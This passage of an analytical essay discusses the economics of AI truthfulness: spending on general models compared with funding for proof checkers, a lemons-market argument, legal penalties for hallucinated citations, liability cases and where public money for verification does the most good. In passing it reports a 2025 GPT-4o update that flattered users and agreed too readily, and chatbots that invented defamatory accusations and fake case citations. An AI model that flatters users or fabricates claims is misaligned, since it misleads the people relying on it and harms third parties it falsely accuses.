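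Start-ups usually announce how much they have raised from investors. The closest equivalent for the large companies is the amount of shares and debt they have sold. Five of them sold $255 billion between the start of 2026 and early June, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

The builders of checkers and modular systems have much less:

| Organisation | Funding | When |
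|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $120 million | November 2025 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million (roughly $80 million) | Whole programme |
| Axiom | $64 million | First round, autumn 2025 |
| LawZero | About $30 million | At launch, June 2025 |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | March 2026 |
| Sequent | $2.2 million | November 2026 |

A funding round valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Sequent, a London start-up, makes a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that the start-up's backers include the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round.

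The amounts in the table add up to about $310 million. At an even pace, $828 billion a year equals that amount every three and a quarter hours. The total is probably too low because the figures for Axiom and LawZero cover only their initial funding, but five times the total would still be less than 0.2% of $828 billion.

However, these totals don't separate spending on the two approaches, because data centres run checkers as well as other AI, along with email and video. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders at the big cloud companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, and both use rented computers to serve customers as well as to train models. Legal and medical products built on language models need the same machines, as does Harmonic, whose AI may try many proof steps before Lean accepts one. Developers of general models also pay for checkers,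 which they use to give models rewards during training, but they don't publish the cost.

Investors also back rivals to large language models. Transformer reports that World Labs, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised about $1 billion or more this year, although AMI Labs had no plans to earn revenue and Ineffable had no product. Each round was more than three times the total in the table. All three companies hope to build systems with very wide uses, which suggests that investors are paying more for generality than for language models in particular.

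### Why private returns favour general models

The developer of a general model can sell it to lawyers, programmers and schools without rebuilding it. Suppose the model costs $1 billion to develop, a specialised product for one industry costs $40 million, and each industry would pay $50 million a year for either. The specialised product brings in $1.25 a year for each dollar invested. The general model brings in only 5 cents if one industry buys it, but more than the specialised product if over 25 industries buy it. With 60 industries, it brings in $3.

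This example leaves out high running costs and intense competition. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than they generated from their operations. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, but the size of the possible market still attracts investment.

Many checkers have a smaller market because each use needs its own specification. A specification for a compression program, for example, can't be reused for tax software. Lean is more general, since it can check proofs in any branch of mathematics, but it is hard to charge for. People trust it partly because anyone can read its kernel or write a competing one. The nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization has developed it since 2023, largely with charitable money. Harmonic charges for finding proofs, which Lean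 then checks at almost no cost.

General models are also easier to advertise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google both highlight accuracy when they announce new models, and the usual benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. A checker's false-acceptance rate would mean little to most buyers, and its maker would have to measure the rate again for each model the checker worked with.

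### A market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognise them. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

Suppose a careful AI system costs $30 a month to supply and is worth $40 to a customer, while a careless one costs $10 and is worth $15. If half the systems on sale are careful but customers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $27.50. Suppliers of careful systems would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Customers then realise that only careless systems remain and pay no more than $15. Nobody can buy a careful system, even though customers value it at more than it costs to supply. In this example, careful systems stay on the market only if they make up at least 60% of those on sale.

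Truthfulness may be even harder to judge than the quality of a used car. The owner of a bad car usually discovers the problem within months, but someone who reads the wrong founding year for a town may never find out. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people reliably noticed errors only in easy sums and many anagrams. Professional buyers can have the same difficulty. Law firms had little independent evidence about LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim until the Stanford team tested it.

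Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. AI has some equivalents. Artificial Analysis publishes hallucination rates that anyone can compare, and a company with a famous chatbot has a reputation to protect. Developers also know less about their product than Akerlof's sellers do, since they can only estimate how often a model is wrong.

The market hasn't collapsed as it does in the example, and the leading models have become more truthful. A more likely result is that companies work hardest on errors customers notice, such as code that won't run, and neglect the ones customers rarely detect.

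Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the system. Li and colleagues mention that ChatGPT falsely included an American law professor in a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper report that didn't exist. The person who asked for the list lost very little. A developer that cares only about what its customers will pay has no reason to consider the professor's loss.

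### Whether users punish "I don't know"

Many people assume that users dislike refusals. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. This prediction is plausible, and AI companies could test it by measuring how many customers leave after a refusal, but they rarely publish such data.

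The evidence about hedged answers is better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, as in the paper's title, participants were less confident in the engine and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers.

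Expressions of uncertainty helped the participants but made them trust the product less. A company that judged its product by how much users trusted it would have a reason to remove those expressions. But the participants weren't choosing which product to buy, and people might come to value a system whose warnings had often proved right.

In April 2025, public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days. The update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, and that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem. Users can reward a fault in individual replies and still object to it once they recognise the pattern.

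### Penalties for professionals

Lawyers have a stronger reason to pay for fewer errors, because courts hold them responsible for what they file. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide involving AI-generated errors in court filings.

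Specialised products don't remove the risk of errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, lawyers used two legal research products and Google's Gemini to help prepare a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and the law firms had to pay about $31,100.

Such payments are a weak incentive on their own. If using unchecked citations led to a $31,100 penalty once in every 1,000 briefs, the expected cost would be about $31 a brief, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawyer's time. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, also in 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. Losing a client that way can cost a firm far more than a fine.

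These penalties affect AI developers only through what law firms buy, but the firms are buying a great deal. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Harvey, a legal AI company, has more than 3,000 customers, up from 1,300 in March, and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue. Harvey also bought Guardrails AI, a start-up that works on the security of AI agents. Its September funding round raised more than all the checkers and modular systems in the table combined.

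Harvey's growth shows that professionals will pay for more than a general chatbot, but it doesn't show that accuracy is the main reason. They may value privacy or a good connection to their own documents just as much. Harvey also depends on other companies' scaling. It built its first legal model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, an open general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well.

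### Liability and accuracy rules

A company that offers customers a chatbot may have to honour what the chatbot tells them. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

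Suing the developer of a general model over false statements can be hard. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. If warnings that cost almost nothing offer this much protection, developers have less reason to pay for accuracy.

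Claimants who can show lost business may do better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that falsely stated the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary.

The EU regulates accuracy more directly. Its data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The privacy group noyb used this rule to file a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered his children. The rule covers only information about people, so it wouldn't apply to an error about a town's founding year.

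The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, but many everyday uses of chatbots fall outside that category. A revised EU directive on product liability, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes mere information, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is a product or mere information. Li and colleagues describe US law as a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and industry rules that is more flexible but lacks coherent safeguards against hallucinations.

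They also warn that making a system more accurate can lead people to trust it too much. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and users catch half of the errors, missing errors in 5% of answers. If the error rate falls to 6% but users trust the system so much that they catch only a tenth of the errors, they miss errors in 5.4% of answers. Researchers need to measure whether people relax this much in practice. The warning applies equally to checkers, because readers may stop looking closely at anything labelled "verified".

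### What the next dollar buys

Even if scaling has produced most of the progress in truthfulness so far, new money might be better spent elsewhere. Funders deciding where to put it need to know the marginal return, which is the benefit from spending a little more, rather than the average return, which is the total benefit divided by the total spending.

Here is a simple model of the difference. Let x be the money spent on general models and y the money spent on checkers, and suppose the benefit is:

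B = a ln x + b ln y

If x dollars go to general models and y dollars go to checkers, and each doubling of either sum brings a fixed gain, then each extra dollar adds less than the one before. One more dollar adds about a/x if it goes to general models and b/y if it goes to checkers, where the constants a and b set the size of the gains.

If x is $828 billion and y is $310 million, x is about 2,700 times y, so the next dollar would be better spent on checkers unless a were more than 2,700 times b.

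But those sums are poor estimates of x and y. Only part of the $828 billion goes to language models, and the $310 million leaves out Harvey, search engines and the checkers that large developers build for themselves. If the true figures were, say, $100 billion and $10 billion, general models would need only ten times the effect per doubling to be the better choice. This is quite plausible for questions that require broad knowledge.

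The formula also wrongly treats the two benefits as independent. Lean was of little use for checking AI-written mathematics until models could write valid proofs, so the value of spending on checkers depends partly on earlier spending on models.

### Who should pay for checkers

One argument for spending public and charitable money on checkers is that companies neglect them. An extra $50 million would increase $828 billion by 0.006%, but it would pay for most of a programme the size of ARIA's. Open checkers also benefit people who never pay for them, including the developers of competing models, so private investors have a weak reason to fund them.

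The usual reply is that companies will build cheap checkers anyway once general models make them useful, and there is some evidence for this. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, is aimed at businesses whose AI agents write more code than their staff can review. Aristotle can now verify C software and Verilog chip designs, so Harmonic evidently expects customers beyond mathematics. General models also make checkers cheaper to build, as when Claude wrote a new kernel for Lean.

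Lean's history is the best argument against waiting for demand before building verification tools. Work on Lean began years before general models could write difficult proofs, and volunteers built much of Mathlib. Lean's community could certify the Riemann proof within a day partly because experts had already vetted the formal statement. A company would have had little commercial reason to pay for that statement in advance. If everyone had waited for demand, the checking would have started much later.

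Funders therefore need to ask how likely it is that someone else would build a particular checker soon. If v is its value to the public and q is that probability, the value a funder adds is roughly:

v × (1 − q)

Suppose a code checker is worth 4 units, an open, dated collection of facts about welfare benefits is worth 1, and both cost the same. If companies are 90% likely to build the code checker anyway, paying for it adds an expected 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 units. If they are only 20% likely to build the collection, paying for that adds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 units, so the collection is the better use of public money. By this reasoning, public funders should be more interested in reference data and independent testing than in products that companies already want to sell.

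People who can judge whether a result is new and important also need to be paid. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the charity Simons Foundation will commit $15 million in money and resources to mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI's collection alone had 719 papers in mid-October, after three withdrawals. If the full $15 million went to reviewing those papers, it would provide about $21,000 per paper.

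This partly supports the view that funders will pay for checking once there is something to check. But two of the three funders also produce the kind of work under review, and a mathematician would find it harder to dismiss OpenAI's results because OpenAI is helping to pay for the review.
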